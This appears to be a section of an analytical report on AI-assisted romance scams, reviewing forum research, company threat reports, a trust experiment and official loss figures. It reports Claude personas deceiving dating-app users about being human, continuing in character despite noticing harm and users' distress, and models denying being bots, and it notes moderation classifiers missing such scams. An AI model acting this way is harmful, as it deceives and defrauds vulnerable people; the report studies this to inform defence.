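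Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that AI had helped beginners. People who could already program said it saved time, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects, while beginners struggled to find and fix the mistakes in its code. They argue that technical skill was already a minor barrier, because criminals could buy or copy ready-made tools and rent services. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's claim, because an AI model that helps a beginner build a worse tool than they could already rent doesn't change much.

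Hughes and colleagues found the clearest uses of AI in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals need large amounts of text and images. Forum users also discussed getting fake social media accounts past identity checks, which resembles part of GTG-50020's work. The study covered only forums that anyone can join, so it could have missed skilled groups that work in private.

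*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) gives a very different picture, based on interviews with 34 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which build false relationships with victims before taking their money. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their language and draft replies. They had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. The sample is too small to show how common AI is across the industry, but the contrast with Dread suggests that forums miss a lot of everyday use and that AI lowers language barriers more clearly than technical ones.

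Some criminal use of AI may escape the notice of both forum researchers and Anthropic. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied freely available models altered to answer harmful requests, and found criminals sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to paid criminal chatbots. Hughes and colleagues, however, found plenty of interest in such chatbots but hardly anyone describing success with them.

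Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads. They found that forum users began using Claude widely in January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Most used it to write the ordinary code behind an illegal business. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many people finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. The card store fits this pattern, since its operator used Claude Code for routine programming in an existing business, several months before this became common on the forums.

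## The romance scam bot and what came after it

Romance scams require a lot of conversation. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia specialise in a version called romance-baiting, which ends in a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* divides it into three stages. In the "hook", workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people on dating sites, ask about their jobs and savings, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. In the "line", they message the victim daily for weeks or months to build a false friendship or romance. In the "sinker", senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest through a fake trading platform. The platform shows invented profits, and the scammers demand made-up fees when the victim tries to withdraw them.

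The first two stages, the hook and the line, need most of the labour. The researchers mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87% of them worked on these stages. Many workers in such compounds are trafficking victims, who follow scripts and face violence if they miss their quotas.

Other romance scammers ask for money directly instead of pitching an investment. *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’* (Linderman, 2026) follows an American woman who sent more than $90,000 to a scammer posing as a soldier, for school fees, medicine and travel papers. They exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days, about 44 a day, while the scammer was also deceiving at least one other woman. A language model can do much of this work because it can write affectionate messages in many languages at any hour.

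### How the Telegram bot worked

The Telegram bot in Anthropic's August 2025 report gave scammers this kind of help through short commands. It passed each request to one of several AI models and, within seconds, returned a reply, a translation or an altered image that the scammer could send to a victim.

Anthropic's report links to a June 2025 account by Frank McKenna, who writes the blog FrankonFraud and calls the service Super-AI. According to FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, the bot was free. The accompanying slides, *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT*, show its commands. The letter S followed by a description produced a picture, such as scenery in Sydney, and FC with two photographs swapped one person's face onto the other.

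McKenna could read users' requests because they appeared openly in the Telegram channel. People asked the bot to praise someone, to answer a question "with high EQ" (emotional intelligence) and to make a picture suggesting that the sender had been in hospital. One user wanted a Chinese message translated into English. In it, the sender told a man named Peter that his daughter was beautiful and that too little rest would raise his blood pressure, and looked forward to going to the supermarket together. A model that receives only this text can't distinguish it from a message to a real partner.

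The bot's operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" and used other models for images. Anthropic says the service supported scams aimed at people in the United States, Japan and Korea, and helped its users avoid the language mistakes that often give scammers away. That is plausible, but "high EQ" was a sales claim, and Anthropic does not compare Claude's replies with those of the other models.

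McKenna counted more than 81,000 members in the channel, while Anthropic reported over 10,000 monthly users of the bot. The two figures are compatible, since people can join a channel without using the bot every month. Neither figure measures the number of victims. The users were mostly scammers, and one scammer may write to dozens of people while several scammers work on the same one. Some users were probably curious or wanted a free chatbot. Anthropic's executive summary mentions criminal operations that "affect tens of thousands of users", which may refer to this bot. If so, the wording is misleading, because these users were customers of the service.

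Anthropic does not explain how the bot reached Claude. The operators might have had their own account, used a stolen access key or bought access from a reseller. The report also leaves out how many messages Claude wrote, whether any victim lost money and what Anthropic did about the bot. In the slides, McKenna says only that Super-AI "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic states outright that the bot used Claude but doesn't say whether it confirmed this in its own records.

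### Testing an AI against human scammers

Anthropic says the bot shows how AI can "dramatically lower barriers to sophisticated social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people. It offers no evidence that the messages worked better than a scammer's own. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested a more ambitious use of AI, in which a model runs the whole conversation.

The researchers told volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised earlier chats and filled in during outages. Other software split up long messages, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Both partners followed a seven-day plan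 based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic.

Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished and completed three questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports average scores of 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the humans. If people trusted both equally, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and connection, but too small in reliability to rule out chance.

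On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The researchers report that 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, or about ten people against four. The result is fragile because every volunteer had both partners, so the comparison depends only on people who installed it for one and not the other. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied only with the AI, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one person complied only with the human, that figure would rise to about 7%, above the usual 5% limit.

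The requests also differed, because the researchers used different apps to keep volunteers from becoming suspicious. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it said it had written itself. Many people would try a friend's own creation more readily than a game, which may explain some of the gap.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than people who run romance scams all day under threat. According to Greenberg, the researchers describe the human texter as an expert in romance scams, which seems overstated. The volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages, and some praised it as a good listener. Constant attention helps in a scam, so this finding may apply to real fraud better than the app test does.

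Other limits are harder to overcome. The volunteers had already agreed to talk, unlike real victims, who choose whether to answer a stranger. Many scams last months rather than a week, and installing an app, unlike sending money, costs nothing. The volunteers were mostly well educated, which might have made them harder to fool than typical victims. Only one worked out during the week that a partner was an AI, but 20 of the 22 picked the right partner once the researchers told them one was an AI. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, though some people may have noticed oddities and dismissed them.

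The experiment is decent evidence that an AI can hold a friendly conversation for a week and win trust. It is weaker evidence about the Telegram bot, whose users ran the conversations themselves and asked for help with single messages. To measure the bot's effect, researchers would have to compare scammers with and without AI help.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the model in the study is no longer available and that it now tests each new model on simulated romance scams. Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of those conversations. The researchers replied that the test probably includes the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than weeks of friendly chat. In their own tests in 2026, Opus 5 admitted to being an AI when someone told it that deceiving people was unethical, but never when someone asked whether it was a bot.

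### The dating apps of 2026

The largest case of this kind that Anthropic has described is in its September 2026 report. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The apps were advertised as having only human users. Anthropic calls the operation a "cousin" of the Telegram bot, but in this case Claude replied to victims directly.

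During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic doesn't say whether that total includes the users' own messages. It works out to roughly 7 messages a day per user and 36 per persona, though use probably varied widely, with many people leaving after a few messages and others writing constantly. One worker could easily write 36 messages a day, but writing for all the personas, nearly 170,000 messages a day, would take a large staff.

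The studio made its money by charging for conversation. Messages and matches used up an allowance, and users bought coins to refill it. No persona had to suggest an investment or invent a medical emergency, so users never reached the point where an ordinary romance scam becomes suspicious. The case is therefore unusual for a romance scam and closer to paid chat in which users are deceived about who they are talking to.

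Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app, and a single exchange did not reveal the payments or the claim that everyone was human. The personas were instructed never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through fixed conversational stages. Separate software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

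Moderation tools that check one message at a time often miss this kind of deception. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three companies' tools on 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, which were written by GPT-4.1 and covered only the first two stages of the scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of them, compared with 97.6% of similar test conversations about tax scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, all for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment.

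In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still answered in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The innocent appearance of each chat explains much of the failure, but in these cases Claude had enough information to see a problem.

The studio still needed gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back from genuine social media accounts, which Claude could not do. These calls and follows helped convince users that the apps were authentic. The feed contained about one real person for every three AI personas. When workers chatted, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow.

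Anthropic gives far more detail about this case than about the Telegram bot. It says the studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers. Anthropic also says it banned the accounts and shared findings with other AI companies, Apple and Google. It published domains and app names but doesn't say how much users spent.

### Other scam networks and the tools they buy

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a less automated operation, run by a network apparently in Cambodia that used ChatGPT mainly to translate chats between Chinese, Japanese and English. Its workers often approached men over 40 by replying to their posts about golf. Fluent language wasn't enough on its own, as some targets recognised the scam or told the workers to leave them alone, and some of the network's public posts got no response.

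A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a partly automated scam that it called "Date Bait". Social media adverts led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT kept them talking. A human "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence is mainly the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify. It attributes much of the scam's reach to the targeted adverts.

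OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) reported on another Cambodian network, which combined romance with investment, gambling and fake police schemes. Its users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and translated conversations about detention and escape attempts. Forced labour may be one reason that full automation has been slow. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI access, and the researchers had no reports of AI running the line stage from start to finish. The dating-app studio came closer to full automation, but it avoided the difficult final stage by charging for messages.

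Scam compounds can also buy software with AI already built in. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security threats, examines two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said in interviews they used. One, KT Smart Translation, combined translation into more than 100 languages with a GPT-4 chatbot that helped workers stay in character. The other, the 007TG suite, included a program that drafted automatic replies and tracked victims as workers passed them to one another. Like the Telegram bot, such tools put several companies' models behind one interface, so a ban by one company may not stop the service.

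C4ADS found Claude listed as one of more than 20 model and provider options in the code of CloudSeven, a 007TG program that managers could use to monitor workers' screens. Di Girolamo could not establish which of these options, if any, did the monitoring. The code shows that the developers made Claude available to their customers, but it does not show that scammers used it.

### Can official losses be tied to AI?

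The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 23,159 complaints about romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, with losses of $929 million. Only 626 of these complaints had a likely link to AI, with losses of $19 million, about 2% of the total. The category also includes callers who pretend to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice, so not all of the $19 million was lost to romance scams.

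The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, collects separate reports. The FTC (2026) reported in May that romance-scam losses had risen by 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million", which must be a slip for billion. The FTC does not say how many cases involved AI. Linderman, writing in July, gives a lower figure from the FTC data then available, $1.3 billion lost by more than 49,000 Americans that year. A victim can report to both agencies, so adding their totals could count some losses twice.

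Losses are rising, but how much of the rise comes from AI is unknown. Among people aged 60 and over, losses to romance scams reported to the FBI grew by half in a year, from $389 million to $584 million, while complaints grew by about a third. More scammers, better targeting and a greater willingness to report could all have contributed. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that this was the FBI's first annual report to count AI-related complaints separately, so there is no earlier AI figure for comparison.

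The 2% probably far understates how often scammers use AI. Someone who receives a well-written message has no reason to mention AI in a complaint, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI may be involved. Romance-baiting losses may also appear under investment fraud, where losses in complaints with a reported AI link came to $632 million. But that total covers many scams that involve no romance, and a scammer who used ChatGPT to polish a message might have got the money anyway.
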